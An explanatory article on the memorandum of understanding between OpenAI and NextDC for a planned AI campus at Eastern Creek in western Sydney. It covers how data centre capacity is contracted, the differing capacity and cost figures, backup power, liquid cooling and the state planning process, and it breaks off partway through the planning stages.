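# OpenAI and NextDC's planned AI campus in Sydney

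## Who are OpenAI and NextDC, and how is data centre capacity contracted?

NextDC is an Australian data centre operator, and OpenAI is the American developer of ChatGPT. On 5 December 2025 they announced a memorandum of understanding (MoU) to develop an AI campus at S7, NextDC's planned site in Eastern Creek, western Sydney. NextDC's *FY27 Guidance Upgrade* (20 November 2026) lists S7 among the projects without customer contracts that "remain on hold".

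In the year between those dates, neither company announced a binding contract for the site. This is not very surprising, because an MoU records what two parties intend to do together, usually without obliging either to buy or build anything, and a large data centre has several more steps to complete before it earns money.

### NextDC

NextDC is listed on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) and has its registered office in Brisbane. It builds halls with electricity, backup generators, cooling, security and fibre connections, and rents them to customers who install their own computers, a service called colocation. NextDC reported in its *Appendix 4E Preliminary Final Report* (2026) that colocation brought in A$389 million of its A$496 million revenue in the year to 30 June 2026. Most of the rest came from managing power and passing on its cost, and from network links. One customer supplied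 33 per cent of revenue and another supplied 18 per cent.

At the end of June 2026, NextDC ran 18 data centres, 17 in Australia and one in Kuala Lumpur that was about a month old. How large the company appears depends a good deal on the measure used. The figures below come from NextDC's *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026).

| Measure | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Meaning |
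|---|---|---|---|
| Built capacity | 207.9 MW | 287.9 MW | Design power of the halls NextDC has fitted out |
| Billing utilisation | 110.9 MW | 175.0 MW | Capacity for which service has begun |
| Contracted utilisation | 244.8 MW | 740.1 MW | All capacity sold, including contracts that start later |
| Forward order book | 133.9 MW | 565.1 MW | Contracted capacity minus billing capacity |

NextDC had sold more than two and a half times the capacity it had built. The 2026 contracted figure includes deals it announced three weeks after the balance date. About half of the year's increase in contracted capacity came from one site, S4 at Horsley Park in western Sydney, where an unnamed customer contracted 250 MW in April 2026. NextDC plans to make S7 even larger, with at least 550 MW, nearly twice the total capacity it had built by June 2026.

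### OpenAI

OpenAI makes AI models and sells access to them. Training models and answering users' requests takes very large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, so OpenAI is mainly a buyer of data centre capacity. NextDC's announcement *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (2025) described a "large-scale GPU supercluster" at S7, meaning many thousands of GPUs networked to work as one computer. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "intends to be an initial offtaker". An offtaker is a customer that takes and pays for a facility's capacity.

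The MoU is part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of national partnerships on data centres, skills and AI adoption. OpenAI launched the Australian part, OpenAI for Australia, on the day it signed with NextDC, and called it the programme's first in the Asia-Pacific region. Despite the programme's name, the S7 agreement is between two companies. OpenAI for Australia also includes a programme for start-ups and a training scheme with Commonwealth Bank and the retail groups Coles and Wesfarmers, meant to reach more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. Neither depends on the Eastern Creek campus being built.

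### Who owns what in an AI data centre

"OpenAI's data centre" is a loose phrase, because several owners usually share such a place.

The developer owns or leases the land and owns the building, cooling plant and generators. Network companies own the wider electricity grid, but the developer may have to pay to connect to it. NextDC pays for all of its grid connections, including substations where needed. It supplies electricity to its customers and charges them for what they use.

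A very large customer often wants the electrical and cooling equipment inside its hall built to its own design. The developer may install this equipment and charge the customer for it. NextDC's spending plan for the year to June 2027 includes about A$500 million of fit-out that customers will reimburse. The customer normally owns the servers and chips, but it may not be the company whose models run on them. NextDC's chief executive, Craig Scroggie, told shareholders in 2026 that "neoclouds" had become an important new group of tenants. These firms fill rented halls with GPUs and rent out the computing, so an AI developer may either rent space from NextDC itself or rent computing from one of NextDC's tenants.

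Neither company said in its December 2025 announcements who would own the chips at S7. iTnews' *NEXTDC to build AI campus and GPU "supercluster" in Sydney* reported that NextDC would host the cluster, which would power OpenAI's services in Australia, but this does not establish who would own the chips. The models would remain OpenAI's, and NextDC, as landlord, would have no claim on them.

During the year to June 2026, NextDC signed long agreements at S4 and at M3, its campus in West Footscray, Melbourne. These contracts are among its largest, and NextDC concluded that it had to account for them as leases. A contract counts as a lease if the customer gets substantially all the economic benefit of an identified asset and decides how to use it. A customer that takes over a whole facility can meet this test, unlike a bank that rents a few racks in a shared hall.

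### Why megawatts

Data centre operators sell capacity in megawatts (MW) of power, and customers reserve it in the same unit. Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the number of chips a hall can hold depends far more on how much power the operator can supply and how much heat it can remove than on floor space. One hall can support several times as much computing as another of the same area.

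Data centre customers normally contract for IT load, which is the power available to the computers themselves. A site draws more power than this because of cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. NextDC reported a PUE of 1.49 across its operating sites in the year to June 2026, up from 1.44 the year before. At 1.49, a steady 100 MW of computing draws 149 MW in total.

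The difference matters for S7 because NextDC has described its size in two ways. The company's web page, *S7 Sydney Data Centre*, lists "550MW+" as IT capacity, but an April 2026 investor presentation, *Record Contracted Utilisation and A$2.2bn Capital Plan*, lists the same number as "total power planned". At the company's average PUE, the campus would draw about 820 MW if 550 MW is its IT capacity, but only about 370 MW would reach the computers if 550 MW is its total power.

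The first reading is probably right, because the April presentation also listed S4's "total power" as about 350 MW, and in November NextDC described S4's slightly enlarged 365 MW as planned IT load. The 820 MW figure is still likely too high. NextDC (2025) said in its second announcement that S7 would use closed-loop liquid cooling, which generally needs less energy than chilling a whole room's air. PUE is also an average over time, whereas a grid connection has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon.

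### From an MoU to a monthly bill

In its April presentation, NextDC describes how it turns bare land into income. It buys the land, obtains power and development approval, adds the site to its pipeline, signs customers, delivers the capacity and bills for it. Dealings with a customer run alongside this process, usually in the order below. Terms vary between deals, particularly in the first two steps.

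1. **MoU or letter of intent.** The parties write down what they hope to do and agree to work on it. Normally neither owes the other any capacity or rent, though some clauses, such as confidentiality, may bind them.
2. **Option or reservation.** An option gives the customer the right to take capacity later on agreed terms. The developer must honour it and the customer may let it lapse. Under a reservation the developer holds capacity for a customer for a time, sometimes for a fee.
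3. **Binding contract.** The customer commits to pay for a stated number of megawatts over a stated term, and the developer commits to supply them by a certain date.
4. **Construction.** The developer must now spend heavily and finish on time. Rent has generally not begun.
5. **Handover.** The developer delivers working halls, often in stages, and the customer installs its equipment.
6. **Billing.** The customer pays its regular fees, plus the cost of its electricity, and the developer must keep the power and cooling running.

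NextDC counts capacity as sold only at the third step. Its order book, NextDC stated in August 2026, "comprises binding contracted commitments only" and leaves out options, reservations, letters of intent and MoUs. The agreement with OpenAI therefore added nothing to the 565.1 MW. The same rule applies to customers that have already signed for something else. When NextDC announced the 250 MW at S4, it excluded the expansion options and reservations that its hyperscale customers held. (Hyperscale means built for one or a few very large customers, typically at tens or hundreds of megawatts.)

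The later steps take years. When NextDC signed the S4 contract in April 2026, it did not expect all of its order book at that time, including S4, to be billing until the financial year ending June 2030. In August it forecast that 197 MW of the order book would start billing in the year to June 2027, 221 MW in the following year and the remaining 147 MW over the two years after that. A late power supply at M3 has since disrupted the schedule for the first 197 MW.

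A binding contract is a much stronger commitment than an MoU, but it does not make a deal certain. NextDC warned investors in April that some of its material contracts depend on regulatory consents, for example from the Foreign Investment Review Board, which vets foreign purchases in Australia. Some also let the customer terminate in certain circumstances, which may include a serious adverse change, a new owner of NextDC or the customer's convenience. NextDC did not say which contracts have which terms. The developer can also owe damages if it delivers late, and credits if it misses its service guarantees.

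### Why developers and lenders want the contract first

A data centre developer pays for land, transformers, generators and concrete long before it bills its first customer, and it owes interest on its debt even if no customer arrives. NextDC spent A$3.4 billion on capital works in the year to June 2026, nearly seven times its revenue.

Large AI halls carry a further risk because they suit one customer's equipment and may not suit the next customer's. An ordinary colocation hall can fill up rack by rack with dozens of tenants. NextDC said in an interview with the ASX, *Funding future tech NEXTDC at the nexus part 1*, that it engineers its hyperscale and AI capacity around the customer's technology. It said of these customers, "They commit to capacity, then it is constructed."

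Lenders can lend against the rent from a long contract with a financially sound tenant, whereas an empty data hall gives them a building to seize but no income to service the debt. The contract needs to run long enough to repay most of the loan, and its value depends on the tenant's ability to pay. In April, NextDC told investors that its existing contracts should eventually yield more than A$1 billion a year in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and that these earnings would support more borrowing.

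NextDC had a more specific plan for S4 and S7. Each site would eventually have its own ring-fenced debt, which lenders expect to recover from that site's income and assets, and outside investors would then buy into a joint venture. NextDC expected to get the best value from such partners "once customer commitments are secured". Customer contracts also made a large difference to its spending on S4. With about 71 per cent of the site's planned capacity under contract, NextDC decided to invest roughly A$1.5 billion there by June 2027. In the same presentation, it listed S7's initial capacity as "TBD".

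NextDC had, however, sometimes been willing to build before it had a tenant. In April 2026 it was planning early works at two other sites, M4 in Melbourne and S5 in Sydney, with first stages of about 10 MW and 20 MW. It set aside A$500 million for each site in the year to June 2027. Building ahead of demand is easier to justify at that scale because a developer can sell 10 MW in small pieces, and it lets the company offer space to customers who need it quickly. By November both sites were on hold, as was S7. NextDC now says it will commit new capital to a project only when it has customer contracts, expected returns above the cost of capital, sufficient progress on power and planning, and funding in place.

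## What did the two companies agree in December 2025?

Most of what is public about the agreement comes from three short texts that the companies issued on Friday 5 December 2025. NextDC filed two releases with the stock exchange, and OpenAI posted a statement on its website, dated 4 December in US time. Neither company attached the MoU, so outsiders know it only through these summaries.

### The three texts

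InvestSMART's *Price-sensitive ASX Announcement for NXT* (2025) gives 8:24 am as the time of NextDC's brief first release. In it, NextDC announced that it had agreed an MoU with OpenAI that day, and that the two would "collaborate on the planning, development and operation" of an AI campus and GPU supercluster at S7. NextDC promised more information "as and when appropriate".

Some of that came later the same day in a follow-up release, *NEXTDC to Join OpenAI for Australia as an Infrastructure Partner*. NextDC (2025) repeated the sentence about collaboration, described the planned cooling and security, and said it expected to deliver the first phase of S7 in the second half of 2027, subject to approvals.

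NextDC attached the part of OpenAI's statement about S7, in which OpenAI wrote that it "intends to be an initial offtaker with the option to scale over time". NextDC never described OpenAI as a customer in its own words.

| Subject | NextDC's opening release | NextDC's follow-up, without the attachment | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work | Planning, development and operation | The same | The same |
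| OpenAI as customer | No mention | No mention | "Intends to be an initial offtaker" |
| Delivery date | No mention | First phase in second half of 2027, subject to approvals | No mention |
| Megawatts | None | None | None |
| Dollar value of the project | None | None | None |

OpenAI's word "intends" describes a plan, and its phrase "an initial offtaker" allows for other customers from the start. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the site would be open to other organisations. OpenAI also described the benefits conditionally, saying the arrangement "would provide" Australia with computing capacity.

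OpenAI published no terms, so the "option to scale" may have meant a contractual option, or simply that OpenAI could ask for more capacity later.

NextDC used "first phase" to mean two things. One was the first phase of the partnership, which "will focus on" S7. That wording suggests that the companies had other sites in mind for later, although NextDC named none. The other meaning was the part of S7 due in 2027. NextDC didn't say how large that part would be, so a single hall might have been enough to meet the 2027 target.

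### What the companies left out

The three texts do not contain several things that anyone trying to value the agreement would want to know:

- how many megawatts OpenAI would take
- what it would pay, and for how many years
- which company would supply the chips, and who would buy them
- whether either company had promised to deal only with the other
- when the MoU would expire if no contract followed.

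The MoU may cover some of these points. Companies often keep prices confidential, and a NextDC spokesperson declined to give Bloomberg further details (*OpenAI, NextDC Plan to Build Large-Scale Sydney Data Center*, 2025).

Whether the MoU was exclusive and whether it had an end date matter more now than they did in December 2025. Without an exclusivity clause, NextDC could offer S7 to another customer and OpenAI could look for space elsewhere in Australia. Any end date may already have passed.

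NextDC gives more detail when it has signed a contract. Four days earlier, in its *Contracted Utilisation and Capex Guidance Update*, it reported contracted utilisation of 316 MW, about 71 MW more than in June. It also raised its planned capital spending for the year by A$400 million to build capacity for the new contracts. It left that spending forecast unchanged on 5 December and next raised it in February 2026.

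### Whether the MoU is binding

Some of the trade press called the MoU non-binding, including TechInformed, which named no source. A version of a Reuters story (2025) on the World Energy website also referred to "the non-binding agreement" in its closing sentence. That sentence does not appear in the fuller copy of the story by Tanishk and Srivastava (2025), *Australia's NEXTDC inks MoU with OpenAI to develop AI infrastructure in Sydney*, so an editor at World Energy probably added it.

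Neither NextDC nor OpenAI said in the December texts whether the MoU was binding. The title "memorandum of understanding" does not determine this, because whether a document binds its signatories depends mainly on what they wrote in it. By contrast, the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) describes the government's own arrangements with AI companies, including an MoU with Microsoft, as "non-legally-binding".

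The trade press was probably still right that the MoU did not oblige either company to buy or build capacity. OpenAI stated only an intention, and NextDC did not add the MoU to its order book. NextDC would have had strong reason to add it if OpenAI had committed to pay for a fixed number of megawatts.

### Where the A$7 billion came from

Much of the coverage valued the project at A$7 billion, a figure neither company had published. The earliest source appears to be the Australian Financial Review, which reported the deal before NextDC's first release. The Motley Fool's *NextDC shares jump 11% on major OpenAI deal* (2025) cites the newspaper for the A$7 billion figure, the 650 MW capacity and the news that OpenAI would be the "anchor tenant". Bloomberg also attributed the sum to the newspaper and converted it to US$4.6 billion.

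In a joint media release the same day, *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, federal ministers Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton wrote that the partnership "will see a $7 billion next-generation data centre built". The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government welcomes OpenAI's investment to NSW* (2025) gave the same amount but called the project a "proposal". Some news reports, including Dawn's *ChatGPT maker strikes deal on $4.6bn AI centre in Australia* (2025), then cited the government as the source of the figure. Neither government explained who had calculated it.

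The value given for the campus does not seem to have come from OpenAI's press material. DISR (2026) released emails under freedom of information law, including the drafts that OpenAI sent to ministers' offices on 4 December. Those drafts do not state a value for the campus. OpenAI had also sent the offices a confidential brief that morning, which is not among the released documents and so remains a possible source.

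NextDC had also given earlier estimates. Brandon How reported in Capital Brief, in *NextDC confirms OpenAI partnership on $7.6b Sydney AI data centre build*, that the company had previously put the cost of developing S4 and S7 together at more than A$15 billion. How gave about A$7.6 billion for S7 alone. Scroggie was less specific on the day, telling iTnews that the project meant "billions in investment". The A$7 billion is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the cost of developing the campus. Neither company said that OpenAI had agreed to pay it.

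### The launch of OpenAI for Australia

OpenAI and the government had prepared the announcement together for some days. Emails released by DISR show that on 1 December an adviser to Tim Ayres, the federal industry minister, gave OpenAI an embargoed copy of the National AI Plan, which the government published the next day. OpenAI held a reception for its new Sydney office on the evening of 2 December. On 3 December it sent officials a draft schedule for the event and press conference on Friday 5 December, and on the morning of 4 December it wrote that it would announce the initiatives "with your Ministers".

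OpenAI sent updated drafts at 7:57 pm on 4 December to recipients including someone at the Treasury and the chief of staff to Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy. OpenAI had removed a space for a government quote, and the sentence in which it "intends to be an initial offtaker" was already in its final form. Officials close to the ministers therefore had OpenAI's cautious wording the night before the ministers announced that the partnership "will see" the data centre built.

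iTnews photographed Ayres with Scroggie and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. A second photograph, in Information Age, shows Kwon and Ayres with Leah Balter of Wesfarmers.

The ministers presented the news as a result of their new plan. In the release by Ayres and colleagues, the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, called it "a terrific outcome for our economy and our thriving tech sector". Ayres credited stable policy, and Charlton wrote that the announcement showed the success of the government's approach. The ministers also said that long-term contracts with new wind, solar or battery projects would supply the campus's energy, a commitment missing from the companies' texts.

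State ministers were equally supportive. Paul Scully, the state's planning minister, said in the NSW Government release that OpenAI's choice of New South Wales "cements the state as a global technology player". Large data centres need state planning approval, and S7 did not yet have all the approvals it needed.

OpenAI for Australia's training figure of more than 1.2 million is mostly a count of people who could take part. According to the draft press release among DISR's documents, Coles would offer courses to all of its more than 115,000 staff, and Wesfarmers to all of its 118,000. Commonwealth Bank would offer its modules to 1 million small business customers. These numbers add up to slightly more than 1.2 million, but OpenAI set no target for how many people would finish a course. The courses were to begin in 2026. The federal release also named the National Rugby League (NRL) as a training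 partner, but OpenAI's statement did not.

OpenAI offered start-ups workshops, mentoring from its engineers, and up to US$15,000 each in credits for using its models. It would run the programme with the venture capital firms Blackbird, Square Peg and AirTree, and hold an annual "Founder Day".

This arrangement was more limited than the one OpenAI had first advertised to governments. When it introduced OpenAI for Countries in 2025, it proposed customised versions of ChatGPT for citizens, national start-up funds with local and OpenAI money, and investment by partner countries in Stargate, its data centre project. A June 2025 briefing for Ayres, also released by DISR, described investment in Stargate as a requirement. The department nonetheless supported "further consideration" of joining. OpenAI's December statement includes none of these three elements and describes no financial commitment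 by the Australian government.

### The share price and the headlines

Reports of the market's reaction differ mainly because journalists checked the price at different times. NextDC's shares stood at A$13.44 before the first release. By 10:12 am in Sydney, minutes after trading began, they had risen as much as 10.9 per cent to A$14.90, according to Tanishk and Srivastava. Kalkine (2025) reported A$14.47 that morning, a gain of more than 7 per cent, and Dawn reported a gain of 4.1 per cent by early afternoon. Parvathy S (2025), in *OpenAI and NextDC Partners to Build $4.6 Billion AI Data Center*, gave a closing gain of 3.1 per cent. That article comes from a market research vendor, but its figure is consistent with the shrinking gains reported earlier in the day.

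If so, the shares lost more than two-thirds of their early gain by the close. A rise of 3 per cent looks modest for a company that had supposedly just secured the main tenant for a A$7 billion project. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and some investors may already have expected such a deal.

Michael McCarthy, who ran the trading platform Moomoo in Australia and New Zealand, told Tanishk and Srivastava that the "guaranteed revenue stream" would attract investors, although none of the three texts guarantees any revenue. But later in the interview he said copyright and power costs could be problems, and warned that the market's enthusiasm "could sour over time as reality bites".

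Headlines and opening lines often claimed more than the companies had. iTnews wrote that NextDC was "to build" the campus. The Market Online reported in *NextDC lands ChatGPT owner OpenAI as big-fish customer* (2025) that NextDC "has agreed to build a blockbuster $7 billion data centre" and that OpenAI's Australian customers "will use" it. NextDC had listed Commonwealth Bank, Canva and other organisations as existing OpenAI customers, but had not said that any of them would use S7. The Market Online also referred to a "monster cash injection", although neither company had mentioned any payment.

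Information Age wrote that OpenAI "will be the first major customer". It also reported, without naming a source, that OpenAI's commitment would create enough demand to make the project economically feasible. This may reflect how much capacity the companies were discussing, but that is hard to check because neither has published a number.

Four days after the announcement, the data centre analyst Jabez Tan (2025) called the agreement a "direct hyperscale colocation deal" in *NEXTDC, OpenAI sign MoU to develop sovereign AI data centre campus*. That would mean OpenAI renting directly from NextDC rather than through a neocloud. OpenAI's word "offtaker" fits this reading, but the companies did not specify the arrangement.

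Climate Control News wrongly reported that the A$7 billion was government funding and that the government had signed the MoU with NextDC. The ministers opened their release by welcoming "a $7 billion boost" to Australia's AI ecosystem, which is easy to misread, but they named OpenAI and NextDC as the parties and promised no public money for the campus.

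## What would be built at Eastern Creek?

The Eastern Creek project predates NextDC's MoU with OpenAI. On 17 October 2024, NextDC announced in *S7 Development* (2024) that it had agreed to buy the land for about A$353 million, before taxes and transaction costs. It expected to fit about 550 MW there, subject to development approval. NextDC still gave that figure in August 2026, so the MoU does not appear to have changed the size of the campus.

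### The land

According to Planning Alerts' *Honeycomb Drive Eastern Creek NSW 2766*, the site is on Honeycomb Drive. It is about 45 km west of central Sydney and 8 km from S4. NextDC put the developable area at about 258,000 square metres, while *NextDC Unveils 612MW S7 Data Centre, OpenAI Stargate Set to Be Customer* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives 255,135, or about 25.5 hectares. NextDC paid a little under A$1,400 per square metre. NextDC (2025) counted the purchase in its capital spending for the half-year to December 2024.

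Eastern Creek appeals to data centre developers because it has a major electricity substation and telecommunications lines nearby. Baxtel's directory page *NextDC* lists buildings by the operators CDC and Stack within about 2.3 km of S7, and Oladimeji reports that the property group Goodman has proposed a 500 MW campus in Eastern Creek.

NextDC plans to use the land at S7 less intensively than at S4. When NextDC announced S4, the site had 124,000 square metres and a target of 300 MW, which has since grown to 365 MW. That is about 29 MW per hectare, compared with 21 MW at S7. S4's buildings have four storeys and S7's would have two, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

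### 550, 612 or 650 MW?

Sources give three different capacities for S7. NextDC has used 550 MW since it bought the land. The state government's project page, *NEXTDC S7 Data Centre, Eastern Creek* (NSW Planning Portal), gives an "operational capacity" of 612 MW. Some press coverage in December 2025, including w.media's *OpenAI and NextDC unveil AUD 7bn plan for sovereign AI campus* (2025), gave 650 MW.

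NextDC's 550 MW figure for S7 is almost certainly IT load, judging by the company's regional total. NextDC's *1H26 Results Presentation* (2026) gives 1,124.3 MW of "total IT power" for New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. The five larger Sydney projects in the same slides add up to 1,073.5 MW with S7 at 550 MW, which leaves about 51 MW for everything else in the region. With S7 at 650 MW, those five projects alone would exceed the regional total.

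The 612 MW is harder to interpret because the portal does not define "operational capacity", but S4 provides a comparison. The state's *NEXTDC S4 Horsley Park (SSD-63741210) Assessment Report* gives that project a "power consumption" of 294 MW, and NSW Planning Portal's *NEXTDC S4 Data Centre Phase 2, Horsley Park* gives a maximum of 134.4 MW for the second phase. In August 2026, NextDC's *FY26 Results Presentation* split S4's 365 MW of IT load into 250 MW in progress and 115 MW still in planning. If those parts correspond to the two phases, the planning figure is about 17 per cent higher than the IT load in both cases. This similarity suggests that planning documents count total power rather than IT load alone.

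The 650 MW figure may come from adding 17 per cent to S7's 550 MW, which gives about 645 MW. How called 650 MW a possible "total power capacity", subject to further planning work.

| Figure | Origin | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 550 MW | NextDC, since October 2024 | IT load |
| 612 MW | Planning application, 2026 | Total power |
| 650 MW | Press reports, December 2025 | An earlier estimate of total power |

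The 612 MW figure is more likely to be total power than IT load. If so, either the overhead at S7 would be only about 11 per cent or the IT load would be nearer 520 MW, and the campus would draw far less than the 820 MW implied by the average efficiency of NextDC's existing sites. But 612 MW could still be the IT load, since NextDC usually writes "550MW+", which allows for a higher figure.

Any of these figures is large for Sydney, which had 757 MW of live IT capacity in the first half of 2025, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank, cited in The Urban Developer's *NEXTDC Plans $7bn AI Campus at Western Sydney Site*. NSW Planning Portal's *Mamre Road Data Centre Campus* describes a 1 GW proposal in neighbouring Penrith, which would be larger than S7.

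### Three buildings or nine

The planning portal describes three two-storey data storage buildings, an on-site substation, 340 diesel generators, fuel storage and car parking. Oladimeji, citing planning documents, counts nine data centre buildings across three blocks.

Both counts are probably right, because the three buildings on the portal seem to be the three blocks, each made up of three adjoining data centres. S4 apparently has a similar layout. The state's assessors described "two, four-storey adjoined data centre buildings" there and labelled them AB and CD, which suggests that each began as two. The 612 MW also divides exactly into nine lots of 68 MW, as it would if NextDC had repeated a standard design nine times, though that could be a coincidence.

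A repeated design would let NextDC build in stages and fit out each data centre for whichever customer signs for it. One-ninth of the campus would be about 61 MW of IT load, roughly the size of M3 in June 2026.

The layout may well change, since the application is at an early stage. NextDC changed S4's layout during the state's assessment, consolidating the buildings and adding a 2.6 km high-voltage connection.

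### What happens when the grid fails

In normal operation, the substation converts high-voltage electricity from the grid to a lower voltage, and switchboards distribute it to the halls. If the grid supply fails, switches disconnect the site from the grid so that its generators can run safely on their own.

When the power fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) respond first and keep the computers running without a break, usually for a few minutes. The portal's short description of S7 does not mention a UPS, but it is standard equipment. In its *Brooklyn Data Centre Preliminary Hazard Assessment*, the engineering firm Jacobs included one in the preliminary design it assessed for a Melbourne project.

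The diesel generators start while the batteries are discharging. They typically reach full speed within about 15 seconds, synchronise with each other and take over the load in steps. They have to power the cooling as well as the computers. A liquid-cooled chip can overheat very quickly if its coolant stops flowing, so designers often put the pumps on battery power too. When the grid has been stable for a while, the site switches back to it and recharges its batteries.

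To carry 612 MW, each of S7's 340 generators would need to supply 1.8 MW. Jacobs assumed 3 MW machines at Brooklyn. With machines of that size, S7 would have 1,020 MW of generation, about two-thirds more than it needed. Operators want spare machines because some will be under repair or fail to start, and a spare at one building may not be able to supply another.

The portal does not list S7's fuel storage. The Mamre Road proposal has 14.43 million litres for 1 GW, and at the same ratio S7 would store about 8.8 million litres. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so this fuel would last a little over two days at full load. After that, the campus would depend on tanker deliveries.

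NextDC considered alternatives to diesel and rejected them, according to its *Backup Power Report* for S4. Diesel is easy to store, and the engines start fast. To limit the effect on neighbours, NextDC proposed putting the generators in sound-insulated enclosures and restricting how often it tests them. Such generators run mostly for testing, unless the local grid is unusually unreliable.

### Why the chips need liquid

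Most server racks are still cooled by air. In its *FY25 Results Presentation* (2025), NextDC estimated that the industry's average rack draws about 15 to 25 kW, rising to 50 kW or more by the end of the decade. It put peak AI racks at about 130 to 250 kW, rising later to 250 to 500 kW or more, and said it was planning for up to 1,000 kW per rack.

To cool a 130 kW rack with air that warms by 15°C as it passes through, fans would need to move about 7 cubic metres of air every second through a cabinet not much larger than a wardrobe. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same heat at about 3 litres per second, because a given volume of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as air for each degree. Liquid cooling also lets engineers pack the chips closer together, which matters because the fast copper links between them only work over short distances.

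NextDC has not published a detailed cooling design for S7. A typical direct-to-chip system works like this:

1. **Chip to cold plate.** A metal plate sits against each chip, and heat passes into coolant running through fine channels inside it.
2. **Cold plate to distribution unit.** Pipes carry the warm coolant out of the rack to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps, filters and a heat exchanger.
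3. **First loop to second loop.** In the heat exchanger, the coolant passes its heat to a separate circuit of water serving the building. The two liquids never mix, so dirt in the building's pipes can't clog the channels on the chips.
4. **Building to outside air.** Pumps send the building's water to coils outdoors, where fans blow air across them. On hot days refrigeration machines, called chillers, may have to help.
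5. **Return.** The cooled water goes back to the heat exchanger, and the cooled liquid in the first loop goes back to the chips.

Both loops in this arrangement are closed, so each recirculates the same liquid. The alternative for the outdoor stage is a cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water and needs a constant supply. NextDC's *Mitigation Measures Table* for an earlier S4 design lists cooling towers on several buildings. For S7, NextDC promised closed-loop cooling that would "not require ongoing potable drinking water".

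That promise does not rule out all water use. The cooling loops need filling and occasional topping up, and the wording would allow recycled water in an outdoor evaporative system. Dry cooling also uses extra electricity, especially on western Sydney's hottest afternoons, when the fans and chillers work hardest.

The halls would need air handling as well as liquid cooling, because network equipment, power supplies and some other parts often still release their heat into the room. In August 2026, NextDC was already building 60 MW of liquid-to-chip capacity at M2 in Melbourne.

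### How many chips could it run?

Neither company has named a chip supplier, but Nvidia is a reasonable assumption. NextDC says it designs its AI facilities to Nvidia's reference architecture. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's 2-Gigawatt Australia Buildout Shows Sovereign AI Demand Is Real* (2026) lists NextDC among eight Australian operators committing land and power for Nvidia systems. The article does not link that plan to S7, and OpenAI also buys chips from other suppliers.

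Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a 2026 system, has 72 GPUs in a rack. This estimate takes 190 kW for each rack, the middle of NextDC's 130 to 250 kW range. It also assumes that 90 per cent of the IT load goes to these racks, with the rest going to storage, networking and ordinary servers:

550,000 kW × 0.9 ÷ 190 kW per rack ≈ 2,600 racks

2,600 racks × 72 GPUs ≈ 188,000 GPUs

| Change to the assumptions | GPUs |
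|---|---|
| None | 188,000 |
| Each rack draws 130 kW | 274,000 |
| Each rack draws 250 kW | 143,000 |
| GPU racks get 80% of the IT load | 167,000 |
| The IT load is 520 MW | 177,000 |
| The IT load is 612 MW | 209,000 |

Rack power affects the estimate most. The 130 kW case is close to Nvidia's 2025 racks, which also hold 72 GPUs, so the campus could run more of these older chips but would get less computing from them. Later racks will draw more power and may hold more GPUs, so power per GPU is a more useful measure. In the main estimate it is about 2.6 kW, including each GPU's share of the other equipment in the rack. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, which Nvidia has at times counted as separate GPUs. Counting them that way would double every figure in the table.

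For comparison, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at its Colossus data centre in Memphis by mid-2025. A finished S7 would have a similar number but would be several times as powerful, because Colossus ran mostly on chips two generations older than Rubin. However, S7 would be finished years later, and AI data centres larger than Colossus have already opened.

These figures are for the full campus, but OpenAI may take only part of it. One of the nine data centres would hold about 21,000 GPUs on the same assumptions.

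### Training or serving users?

The campus could both train AI models and run them for users. Training a large model requires many thousands of chips linked closely enough to work on one calculation, and the "large-scale GPU supercluster" in OpenAI's announcement sounds designed for this. But a training cluster can be almost anywhere with cheap, plentiful power, because no user is waiting for it to respond, and land in Sydney at nearly A$1,400 per square metre is an expensive place to put one.

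The campus would probably be used mainly to serve users, which engineers call inference. iTnews reported that the cluster would power OpenAI's services in Australia and let the company assure local customers about where their data is handled. In August 2026, NextDC similarly argued to investors that inference needs to be close to the data of businesses and governments, and that its city sites are well placed for it.

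Speed is a weaker reason. Sydney is about 12,000 km from Los Angeles, and a signal takes at least 120 milliseconds to travel there and back through optical fibre. That delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation but hardly matters when a model takes several seconds or minutes to answer.

The extensive back-up power also suits inference better than training. An interrupted training run can restart from its last saved copy with some lost work, but a bank or hospital using the service would lose access to it.

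Australian users may not be able to keep 188,000 GPUs busy, especially overnight. In its December release, NextDC called Australia a "regional infrastructure partner", so OpenAI may also have had customers elsewhere in Asia in mind. It could also use idle chips for training or non-urgent work.

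## What approvals, electricity and water would the campus need?

NextDC cannot open S7 without planning consent from the New South Wales government and a connection to the high-voltage grid. It had announced neither by November 2026. It had also changed its cooling plan because there was no pipeline for the recycled water it had hoped to use.

### The planning route

A data centre that would draw more than 15 MW is a State Significant Development (SSD), so the state assesses it instead of the local council. S7 would draw about 40 times that much. The NSW Planning Portal lists eight stages:

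1. **SEARs.** The applicant outlines the project. The planning department asks councils and agencies for advice, then issues the Secretary's Environmental Assessment Requirements (SEARs), a list of what the environmental impact statement (EIS) must cover.
2. **Prepare EIS.** The applicant commissions studies of noise, air pollution, traffic, energy and water.
3. **Exhibition.** The department publishes the EIS for at least 28 days and invites comments.
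4. **Collate submissions.** The department gathers the comments and sends them to the applicant.
5. **Response to submissions.** The applicant answers them and may redesign the project.
6. **Assessment.** Planners weigh the effects and may ask for more information.
7. **Recommendation.** They recommend approval or refusal, and draft any conditions.
8. **Determination.** The planning minister decides. Officials can do so on the minister's behalf if the council does not object, there are fewer than 50 public objections and the applicant has declared no political donations.

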